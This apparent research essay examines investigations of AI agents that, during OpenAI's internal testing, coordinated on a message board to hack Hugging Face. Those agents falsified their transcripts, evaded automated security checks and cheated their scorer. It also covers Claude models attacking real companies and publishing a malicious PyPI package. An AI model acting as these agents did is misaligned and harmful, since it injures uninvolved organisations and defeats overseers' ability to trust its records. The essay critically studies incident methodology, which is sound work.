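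From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of it, because some stop early and others have gaps where the agent's environment reset itself. The sample supports the first figure fairly well, because if the true share were only 95%, a sample would contain 99 or more traceable messages only about 4% of the time.

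However, the check starts from messages, so it mostly tests whether the set includes the agents that posted a lot. It would not reveal that the set was missing an agent that read the board without ever posting, or one that communicated only through other channels. The investigators found several such channels, although they think these carried a small minority of the traffic.

### What the fuller set changed

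After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second visit, they understood much better how the agents reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages they sent, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. For example, they couldn't tell whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent, so an apparent leader that issued hundreds of assignments might have been several agents using one name.

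With the fuller set, they could trace almost any message to its author, and found that a name did usually belong to one agent. They established PHASEONE[big]'s role by following the large joint projects from one agent to the next. They also discovered that some agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier AI search for deception had missed. According to Greenblatt, the team's view of the agents' goals also changed greatly during this visit.

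If the investigation had ended on 6 August, the published report might have missed the falsified transcripts. It would have included a warning that important events could be missing, but readers tend to remember findings better than warnings.

The investigators did not redo all their earlier work on the fuller set of transcripts. Their checks on whether agents understood that the attack was out of bounds used only small samples of the original 285 transcripts.

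### The terms of access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, although the original plan was for only two days. They agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
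6. Did they collaborate to a significant extent?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to what happened?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts come from 7 July or later. That period excluded 19 July, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

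OpenAI had the right to remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. Among other things, it removed the size of agents' budgets, some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, and figures on how often the agents' environments reset. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

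The limit of thirty raw reasoning excerpts matters most to anyone using the report as evidence about reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they selected the thirty they considered most important, which is better than if OpenAI had chosen them. But because the excerpts were chosen for importance from more than a thousand long transcripts, they show that certain thoughts occurred and almost nothing about how often.

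Wijk and colleagues state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. They defend the arrangement partly by saying that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these concerns influenced judgement calls while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their findings. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

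Critics have objected that nobody in another industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI could cut material from the report, and it will decide whether to invite the same people back. Some critics want outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations. Others complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, given what the agents later did to OpenAI itself.

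The critics are right about the terms, and the investigators concede that the terms had some effect. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of data, but OpenAI decided to go ahead without it because collecting it would take substantial extra time. Less than two weeks later, after its own test had confirmed how much was missing, OpenAI supplied most of what they wanted. It didn't have to do this, and another company could have published with the 285 transcripts and a caveat.

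There is no sign that the terms led the investigators to publish anything false. The main drawback of the terms is that nobody outside OpenAI got to ask certain questions.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The report drew on the outside investigators' work, but they did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI's report covers much that the independent investigators could not. It describes events from April to 20 July and gives a much fuller account of the damage. It reports, for example, that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also searched the chains of thought from earlier training runs. In runs that contributed to the internal model, it found that agents cheated more and probed forbidden systems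 more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This is evidence about how the behaviour arose, which was outside the independent investigation's scope.

The text of OpenAI's report doesn't quote any chain of thought, and one commentator complained that the report contains almost no verbatim reasoning. The closest the report comes is one real message between agents, from May, in which an agent asks for a missing file, and an invented message that OpenAI labels as hypothetical. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's descriptions of the reasoning. For instance, OpenAI writes that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, but gives no example.

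The two accounts differ on some details. OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. OpenAI also dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, about seven hours before PHASEONE10841 asked for help. They may only be using different definitions of a message, because PHASEONE10841 had experimented with the store for about seven hours before using it to contact anyone.

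The two accounts differ more seriously about the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas the outside investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those transcripts came from a different log, but neither side says they did.

They also disagree about motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. An analysis agent classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that around 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart,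 so OpenAI's description may fit a fair number of agents. But OpenAI quotes no reasoning to show that it fits the whole attack.

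## How are general findings drawn from more than a thousand transcripts?

An AI model usually labels the transcripts, and people check a small part of its work. The estimates of the agents' motives and the figure of about 700 attackers were both produced this way. Wijk and colleagues had little choice, given the volume of text. The AI agents that helped them wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and even this was more than the researchers could check closely.

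### How a sweep works

The main tool was the *classifier sweep*, in which an AI model searches every transcript for one specified behaviour, such as trying to warn a human about the hacking. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which read each transcript one context window at a time (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, if any. For each entry, it explained what was happening, added a subcategory where one applied, rated how important or interesting the entry was from 1 to 5, and gave a reason for the rating.

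An analysis agent, also running on Sol, then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, including some from each subcategory. It could look up the surrounding passages, or send another agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote up how common and important the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples. The investigators read these write-ups and compared selected passages with the raw text. Greenblatt says they did their best to check the most important claims by hand, and tried to get the agents to set out their evidence clearly enough to make this possible.

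The random selection came from entries the sweep had already picked out. An analysis agent could therefore recognise a false alarm, but would not normally see a case the sweep had missed. The investigators also read some randomly chosen passages themselves, which could have revealed such cases, but they don't say how many they read.

On the first visit, each search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The investigators developed eight full sweeps on the second visit and four more on the third, and eventually ran all twelve on the full set.

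| Sweep | What Sol looked for | What the investigators did with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Attacking Hugging Face, or clear steps towards it | Based the estimate of about 700 attackers on it |
| Other channels | Communication outside the main message board | Learned of several other channels |
| Message deletion | Attempts to delete or change messages on the board | Found attempts, but no successes |
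| Intermediate targets | Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | Read the analysis quickly |
| Large joint projects | Work on big projects with other agents | Barely read it |
| Team structures | Sophisticated forms of coordination | Barely read it |
| Helping peers | Help with no clear benefit to the helper's own task | Found many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Attempts to deceive people | Found some examples |
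| Evading security checks | Sophisticated evasion of automated monitoring | Barely read the final version, and took examples from an earlier run on about 285 transcripts |
| Transcript tampering | Attempts to falsify the agent's own record | Followed it up and found 96 transcripts with falsified entries |
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | Plans to doctor the reasoning itself to fool the scorer | Found no evidence of it |
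| Alerting humans | Attempts to warn people, or thoughts of doing so | Got ten hits, of which three to six were real |

The twelve sweeps of the full dataset did not produce findings of equal standing. Wijk and colleagues base their claims about joint projects and teams largely on tracing messages from one agent to another, rather than on the two sweeps devoted to those subjects.

### Where the analysis agents went wrong

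Some of the mistakes were simple but went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that was free to look for anything interesting found some good examples of agents in conflict, but it also made many claims that were not supported when checked. Near the end, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the agents' messages into 56 kinds of work. It was so unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts that the investigators merged the two categories in their charts. They never had a chance to check what surrounding text Terra had been given.

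Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent in the incident used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not explicitly say that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission and, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner had too.

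Neither summary was an outright lie. But a charitable reading probably biases every label in the same direction, and reading a thousand more transcripts with the same model would not correct that bias.

The failures fit the findings of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. It is easy to verify which command posted a particular message, because the text either matches or it doesn't. Deciding whether an agent meant to mislead somebody is a judgement about an adversary. An investigator can therefore rely on Sol much more for matching messages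 to commands than for judging intent.

Sol may also have misled the investigators deliberately. They could not rule this out because Sol had taken part in the incident, and they worried that reading about the agents' collusion might prompt more of it. They noticed no specific lies but are not confident that they would have. A model that wanted to protect the agents would do best to leave things out, and this method is worst at catching omissions. However, Sol reported a lot that reflects badly on the agents, including the falsified transcripts. Ordinary unreliability seems enough to explain the errors the investigators found, but it may not explain any they missed.

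### Checking a classifier against people

Researchers usually address this by measuring how often the classifier is wrong. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how, drawing on the practice of METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart and others. People label a sample of transcripts, ideally without knowing what the classifier decided or what result the researcher expects. Comparing their labels with the classifier's gives its *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases, and its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that it flags. The sample has to include transcripts that the classifier did not flag, because any cases it missed will be among them.

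In their worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, apparently because some had refused to do them. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. An AI classifier given written definitions did far better, choosing the right one of four categories for 99% of 400 labelled samples. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, it scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity.

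Wijk and colleagues publish no such figures for their sweeps, apart from the rough count of false alarms in the search for agents that thought of alerting humans. Producing them would have been harder than in the worked example, where a single researcher labelled refusals, which are fairly obvious. The Hugging Face transcripts are too long to label by reading them through, and Dubois and colleagues list as an open question how quickly a classifier's reliability falls as transcripts get longer. With more time, Wijk and colleagues could have labelled a few hundred short excerpts for the most important sweeps, which would have made their numbers much easier to use.

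Dubois and colleagues also suggest running the same search with several models and reviewing the cases where they disagree. This is particularly useful because AI graders sometimes favour their own output, or that of similar models. Wijk and colleagues say they used only OpenAI models to analyse OpenAI agents. They may have had no alternative, since OpenAI would presumably have objected to a competitor's model reading its raw chains of thought.

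Other tools for this work are designed much like the sweeps. Docent, from the AI research group Transluce, has a model apply a rule to each transcript separately and then groups the results, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains. But Docent also makes human labels a regular part of the process. Experts can mark up transcripts together, and Transluce recommends using their labels to improve the model's instructions.

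### What counts as a case

A classifier that agrees with its human labels may still be counting the wrong thing. When Dubois and colleagues reviewed their nearly perfect results, they noticed that some models had abandoned the exercise, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the equipment was faulty. They decided that this was a kind of refusal and rewrote the definition to include it. That may have been sensible for their exercises, but many tasks in ExploitGym really were impossible, and there the same definition would class an agent that correctly gave up as refusing.

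Findings can depend heavily on which behaviours are counted separately. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises, distinguishes refusing from giving up. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Several others often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said, in effect, that the task could not be solved.

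In the Hugging Face investigation, the estimated share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts fell from about 50% to about 20% when the definition changed. The earlier estimates used looser criteria and also included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The final classifier seems to have applied its instructions narrowly, and Wijk and colleagues, who published its result as "at least 20%", expect that it is too low. In a set of 1,300 agents, the two figures correspond to about 650 and about 260. By comparison, the margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about two percentage points either way.

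The figure of 700 attackers also depends on how the sweep defined an attacker. It included any agent that did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. This definition is reasonable for estimating how many agents contributed, but some of the 700 may never have interacted with Hugging Face's systems.

More data can't settle questions like these, and people don't always agree on them. According to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, which describes Transluce's work, even humans find it difficult to agree on a definition of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An investigator can at least publish the exact instructions given to the classifier, so that readers know what the percentage measures.

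### From hits to a rate

Once the definition is fixed, the number of hits still has to be corrected for the classifier's errors. Let p be the true share of transcripts that contain the behaviour, s the sensitivity, and f the share of clean transcripts that the sweep wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

The 96 transcripts with falsified entries are 7.4% of 1,300. Nobody has measured s or f for this search, but trying invented values shows how much depends on them.

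| Share of real cases caught (s) | True share with no false alarms | True share if 2% of clean transcripts are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 70% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 14.8% | 11.2% |

Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat above 7%, because they know the sweep missed several cases, including PHASEONE10841, the founder of the message board and one of the agents they had studied most closely. They attribute most of the misses to the complexity of the falsification, which often happened in background processes that Sol found hard to follow. The search for other communication channels also missed a channel, which was found only by chance during the sweep for deleted messages.

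When a behaviour is rare, a large share of the hits from even a very accurate sweep will be false alarms. The search for agents that considered alerting humans got ten hits, of which four to seven were wrong. If each hit came from a different transcript, the sweep wrongly flagged at most about half a percent of the clean transcripts. The share of wrong hits was still high because real cases were about as rare as mistakes.

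The conclusion that agents hardly ever considered alerting anyone is nevertheless fairly safe. If the sweep caught only one case in five, six real hits would imply thirty cases, or 2.3% of the transcripts. To make the behaviour common, the sweep would have to have missed nearly all of it. (It could also have been common without appearing in the written reasoning, which no sweep can detect.)

Small samples give much weaker assurance. If a share p of transcripts shows some behaviour, the chance of finding none in n random transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour present in 10% of transcripts and a sample of 30, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding no cases in 30 transcripts therefore rules out only true rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, though for ten transcripts the exact figure is about 26%. If the classifier catches only half of the real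 cases, the limit for 30 transcripts rises to about 19%.

Wijk and colleagues report that, in scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, they saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. On its own, this result would be compatible with one agent in ten having thought so. The transcripts also came from the original 285, so even that limit applies only to the kind of agents OpenAI had selected.

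A positive count from a small sample is just as imprecise. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. That is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%. The estimate still supports the claim that this agent's influence was wide, which is the only claim the investigators use it for.

Few people measure how many cases a classifier misses because doing so takes so much reading. If 1% of the unflagged excerpts contained a missed case, a person would have to read about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

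### A thousand agents on one message board

A random sample of these agents is enough to justify the calculations if the question is what they did that week. Predicting what similar agents would do on another occasion also requires the agents to have acted independently of one another, and they plainly didn't. Hundreds of them switched to attacking Hugging Face within hours of reading on the board that somebody had found a way in. Without that message, most of them might have carried on with something else, so the participation rate of more than 90% is partly a result of that one message.

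The agents' mailboxes are an example of this problem. More than 19,000 messages used personal mailboxes, but there may be only a handful of observations of how readily an agent invents one. When Wijk and colleagues traced the idea, they found that one agent had created a mailbox on 9 July that nobody used. A second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea about five hours later, and others then adopted it.

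Statisticians express the cost of this kind of dependence as a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of agents in a group, and r measures how much more alike two agents from the same group are than two from different groups. r is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all agents in a group behave identically. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would provide as much information. With 100 agents on the same board and an illustrative r of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Since 100 ÷ 10.9 is about 9, the 100 agents would provide about as much information as nine agents that had never been in contact.

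Adding more agents from the same board hardly helps. With the same r, 1,200 agents are still equivalent to just under ten independent ones, and the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. A few agents from each of twenty separate boards would provide more evidence than all 1,200.

The value of r is unknown, and researchers can't estimate it from this incident because measuring how alike the members of a group are requires more than one group. Ordinary tests are better for this. AISI's 6,390 attempts came from nine models and 71 exercises, which works out to ten attempts per model per exercise. Researchers can check whether one model's refusals are spread across the exercises or concentrated in a few, and adjust their margin of error accordingly.

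### Anecdotes beside counts

Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to base their conclusions on systematic counts and to use examples only to communicate a result. This advice is right for claims about frequency, but one well-documented example can show that something is possible. A single transcript with a provably false entry refutes the assumption that the transcripts are always accurate. Investigators can also learn from examples what to count. Wijk and colleagues created the sweep for transcript tampering only after follow-up work on an earlier deception sweep had uncovered some cases of it.

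Published examples are unlikely to be typical, because Sol and the analysis agents picked out the most striking entries before the investigators made their own choice. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the analysis agents' choices made the reasoning of the agents under investigation look more innocent, and their teamwork more impressive, than they really were.

The details of an anecdote can also be unreliable. The investigators added some to the published report after they had left OpenAI and could no longer look anything up. They admit that they lost track of which agent wrote one line they quote, and that they joined two fragments into one message without being sure they belonged together. They had read many similar passages, so the general point probably stands, but the exact wording isn't reliable enough to base an argument on.

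Statements that give a frequency in words, without a count, are the hardest to assess. For example, the statement that agents reasoned "very frequently" about evading automated security checks comes from a summary that Sol wrote for one of the scans. The summary's examples show that such reasoning occurred, but a model that has mainly read passages selected for a behaviour cannot reliably judge how common that behaviour is. The published report gives no count of the agents that reasoned this way.

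## Did the agents know that their actions were not wanted?

Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then attacked it, so in that sense they knew. But "they knew" usually suggests more, such as an understanding that they were wronging real people, and there is less evidence for that. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports the finding under the heading "They knew they were breaking the rules". The text beneath it makes the weaker claim that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and an action can be outside an assignment without breaking a rule.

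### Five things "knew" can mean

An agent that hacks a company may know any of five things about what it is doing. Showing that it knew each one requires different text, and for each there is a kind of remark that can be mistaken for evidence.

| What the agent knew | Text that would support it | Text that is easy to mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| The action lay outside the task | A comparison between the action and the assignment | A remark that the action probably won't help |
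| A rule forbade it | A restatement of an instruction the agent really had | A prediction that the scorer would fail it |
| Humans would object | A prediction of how the developer, the user or the victim would react | Worry about an automated check |
| It was wrong | A judgement that doesn't depend on a rule or penalty, such as concern about harm | A question like "is this ethical?" that the agent never answers |
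| Its effects were real | A description of the target as a live system belonging to an outsider, ideally with the clue that gave it away | The company's real name, which a simulation could also contain |

An agent can know some of these things without the others. If nobody has told it what it may do on the internet, it can't know that a rule forbids an attack, but it may still realise that the victim would object. If it thinks the network is a simulation, it may know the rules and still see no harm in breaking into a company, because it believes the company isn't real.

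### What the agents wrote

The evidence that the agents knew what was not wanted is strongest for the rule about how to get the flag. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw, so getting the flag any other way broke a rule that the agent had been reading since the start of its run. An investigator hardly needs the agents' statements here, because their behaviour makes no sense unless they understood the rule. The agents could calculate the right flag within hours, yet many spent days trying to make it look as though they had captured it properly.

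The agents had mainly understood, though, that breaking the rule would make them fail the task. An agent can try very hard to evade a penalty without having any view on whether the people who set it would object.

The rule was also about flags, not about attacking Hugging Face. To see that the attack was not allowed, an agent had to work out what its instructions implied about other people's computers. One agent did so, writing, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). This is probably the best sentence in the published evidence because it compares what the agent was allowed to do with what the agents were doing, and an investigator can check it against the instructions.

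The scans of 10 to 30 transcripts found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. Wijk and colleagues add that the same was true of other ways of cheating, and that agents often wrote that what was happening was unintended. They give no frequency more precise than "often", and they include remarks about other agents' conduct as well as the agent's own. None of the twelve sweeps of the full dataset addressed this question specifically.

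The published account is inconsistent about whether the agents thought the attack was wrong. Wijk and colleagues write in their opening summary that agents realised the activity was "out of scope and unethical", but in the detailed section they say only that agents would sometimes question whether taking part was ethical. Only the detailed version is supported by examples. In one, which they paraphrase, an agent asked whether a powerful technique was ethical and within the scope of its task. This shows that the agent raised the issue, but not that it concluded the technique was unethical or out of scope.

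The published excerpts contain even less about whether humans would object. A few agents predicted how an outsider would react to something, but the excerpts rarely mention how OpenAI's staff would feel about the attack. Perhaps the agents thought the staff's reaction was too obvious to write down. They may equally not have considered it, since the scorer was the only reader they seemed to care about.

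The most quoted passage comes from an agent that wrote "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By writing "however", the agent treated the limit as a reason against continuing. It then gave two reasons for overriding the limit, but did not dispute that it applied. So the agent had the information that the exploit was out of scope when it acted. It is less certain that the two reasons caused it to continue, because an agent that was going to continue anyway could have written the same thing.

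### When a scruple changed what an agent did

A statement of conscience is cheap. A model that has learned from a great deal of human writing can produce "is this ethical?" at the point where a person would, and carry on exactly as it would have done without it. If the agent then holds back from the very thing it expressed doubts about, this explanation gets harder to believe. In terms of odds:

odds that the scruple had an effect, after seeing restraint = odds before × P(restraint | it had an effect) ÷ P(restraint | it had none)

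Suppose an investigator starts at even odds that the scruple an agent wrote down affects what it does. To use invented figures, the agent might hold back nine times in ten if the scruple affects its behaviour, and three times in ten, for other reasons, if it doesn't. Seeing the agent hold back then raises the odds to three to one. But if the action was of no use to the agent, it would nearly always have held back whatever it wrote, so its restraint is almost no evidence that the scruple had an effect. The investigator therefore needs to ask in each case what the agent gave up by holding back.

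One agent had a key that would have let it reboot or delete machines running at Hugging Face. In the investigators' paraphrase, it noted that doing so was not part of its task and posed huge ethical risks, and decided to hold off. (Axios puts "huge ethical risks" in quotation marks, as if quoting the agent.) The agent went on investigating and kept using credentials it had no right to. It gave up little by holding off, since deleting machines would not have told it anything about the scorer and might have cut off its own access. A reboot might have seemed more useful to an agent that hoped to force a reset of its target, but nothing published suggests that this one had that aim.

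Another agent declined to take part at all. It inferred that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had used it to upload malicious datasets. It called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. This refusal is better evidence because the agent gave up something that nearly all its peers thought worth pursuing.

It is also the only outright refusal that Wijk and colleagues describe. Up to about 50 of the agents already established on the board when the attack began did not join in. Some may have refused on principle, and others may have been busy or out of budget. Their transcripts would be the obvious place to look for scruples that kept an agent from joining, but the investigators give no breakdown of those transcripts.

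The best example is an agent that discovered that the hijacked computing environment had access to somebody's email credentials. It considered sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access. This could well have been useful, since agents had been requesting access to such datasets and had sometimes heard nothing back. But the agent wrote that "direct emailing real researcher could be seen social engineering" (manipulating a person to get into a system), and it asked on the message board for consent or a veto.

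A second agent reasoned that the email would probably be unwanted contact or social engineering, and vetoed it. The first agent wrote "Clear VETO, do not email" and appears to have complied. The two agents expressed the same concern somewhat independently, and it stopped a promising plan. An investigator should still distinguish their motives. The second agent acted on the concern, but the first may have been acting on it or following the board's custom of respecting vetoes, which had developed mainly to stop agents from interfering with one another's work.

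The same episode shows that an agent's scruples can be narrow. The agent that had asked recorded the veto as coming from "38148C", probably the same 38148c that had opened the way into Hugging Face. If so, 38148c objected to a polite email but not to the break-in. Read alone, the veto would wrongly suggest a general respect for other people's boundaries. Claims that an agent knew something was wrong therefore need to specify which action they mean.

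Wijk and colleagues found some other agents that made small changes for ethical reasons while continuing the attack, and concluded that such concerns rarely limited agents' actions materially. The rest may still have known that their actions were not wanted, since an agent can know this and act anyway. But for most agents, the investigator can judge this only from what the agent wrote.

### Other readings of the same words

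Developers train models to answer cautiously, and the agents might have repeated some of that phrasing in their reasoning out of habit. This is a good explanation of the vaguer remarks. In one published paraphrase, an agent considering deleting part of its record asks whether this is ethical. The next thing the investigators chose to include is that the deletion would probably be detectable, and the ethical question has no visible effect on the agent's reasoning.

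The agent was probably not reciting a stock phrase when it wrote "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", because the remark depends on what the user had authorised in this particular test. Specific remarks like this deserve much more weight than general ones that would fit any task, but a classifier that counts both as "ethical hesitation" does not distinguish between them.

The agents might also have thought that they could get permission from the message board. When one of them found that it had working credentials for a cloud service, it noted, in paraphrase, that there were no HOLDs (the board's signal for telling others to wait) and that nothing on the board prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It was checking whether it was allowed to use them, but the board had no authority to permit this. Wijk and colleagues accept that agents may have taken requests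 on the board for instructions, and an OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had received some training in collaborating with one another. OpenAI says it trained the internal model partly to improve such collaboration, but through an official tool rather than an improvised board.

If the agents were deferring to the board, that would weaken the claim that they knew humans would object, or that they knew the attack was wrong. It would barely weaken the claim that they knew the attack was outside their task. A temp who takes orders from a confident stranger in the corridor may think the work is authorised while knowing that it isn't what the agency sent him to do.

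Obeying an order also doesn't seem to have been the usual reason for joining. In the rough classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 had an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour, among their motives. The agent that wrote "peers doing it" was following an example rather than an order.

The scans were also too small, and their source too selective, to rule out a minority of agents that honestly thought the attack was part of the test. Sol's tendency to side with the agent it was reading about could have distorted the result, but it isn't obvious in which direction, because signs of scruples make the agents look better while signs that they knowingly ignored the limits make them look worse.

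I would expect a larger search to turn up some agents that were confused about what they were allowed to do.

 It would be more surprising to find many, given how plainly the instructions ruled out other methods.

### Did the agents think the targets were real?

None of the twelve sweeps looked for agents that thought Hugging Face was simulated, so the evidence from that incident is incidental. It suggests that the agents thought Hugging Face was real. The agent with the email plan wrote of a "real researcher", and another described something it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact", though neither was answering a question about simulation.

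Some agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the programs they were meant to break into. PHASEONE[big], the main organiser of the earlier projects, sent agents to look for such a connection, though it noted in its message that Hugging Face's systems were "likely" separate. An agent that thought the systems were connected would have seen the attack as tampering with the test's own machinery, which is still cheating but doesn't harm an uninvolved party.

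In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, whether Claude knew its actions were unwanted depends almost entirely on whether it believed the targets were real. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Its task was to break into other machines, so attacking whatever it found was arguably what it had been told to do. Three models were involved, and each behaved differently.

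In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later writes that when models recognised a real system and kept going, they did so because they assumed this was part of the challenge, but by its own count that describes only two of the four runs. Anthropic doesn't explain the other two, which look more like the Hugging Face case.

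Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run it had written that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake because the date was in 2026 and it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for the websites' identity, though the date and the authorities were both genuine.

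Either Mythos 5 had the moral judgement but got the facts wrong, or it settled on the version of the facts that let it continue. There is some evidence for each reading, but a single run can't show which is right. When automated scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the test, which is consistent with a sincere belief that everything was staged. But it never reconsidered this belief, even after searching for a free phone number, failing to get money to pay for one, and finally finding an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that the situation wasn't staged.

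The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, apparently assuming that it was all part of the exercise. It then noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. This is the clearest case in either company's account of a model's belief affecting its actions, because both changed within a single run.

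This was also the newest of the three models, and Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It rightly cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and came across different clues.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempts failed and, to the best of AISI's knowledge, nobody came to harm, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

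The paper describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agents believed they were real. The agents had internet access by design, so they had less reason to assume they were in a simulation than Claude did when Anthropic's prompt told it there was no internet access. But AISI had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online, which Out-Law, a legal news service, reports as one of five factors that may have contributed to their behaviour. Without such instructions, an agent could hardly know that a rule forbade an attack, though it could still know that a stranger would object to one.

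Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". An agent can deceive a character in an exercise as readily as a real person, and a hacking exercise may well call for deception, so these signs don't prove that the agents thought they were dealing with real people.

### Is "know" the right word?

Wijk and colleagues write that agents "knew" the attack was out of scope, and Anthropic writes that Claude "convinced itself" it was in a simulation. This language is open to a serious objection. When a person knows that something is wrong and does it anyway, we also assume that they felt some reluctance, that they could have stopped, that they will remember it, and that the act reflects their character. None of this follows from a sentence in a transcript, but words like "knew" imply it without argument, especially when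 the evidence is a handful of striking quotations.

Mental language can also seem to explain an action when it only redescribes it. "It attacked because it didn't care about the rules" adds nothing to "it wrote down the rule and attacked" unless it helps us predict something further, such as what the agent would do if the stakes were higher.

The usual reply is that investigators need only a functional sense of "know". In this sense, an agent knows something if it is true, the agent got the information from an identifiable source, and the information can guide the agent's behaviour in more than one way. For example, we can say that a chess program knows its king is in check without deciding whether it cares.

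This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, and whether the agents met it depends on what they might have known. They easily meet it for the rule about the intended flaw. They got the rule from their instructions, and it guided them in several ways. They held back flags they could have submitted, warned newcomers not to look at theirs, and built tools to fake a legitimate capture. The agents that said the attack on Hugging Face was outside the task also meet the standard for knowing that, though it guided very little of what most of them did. Apart from the agent that refused to join, hardly any agent in the published record meets the standard for knowing that the attack was *wrong*.

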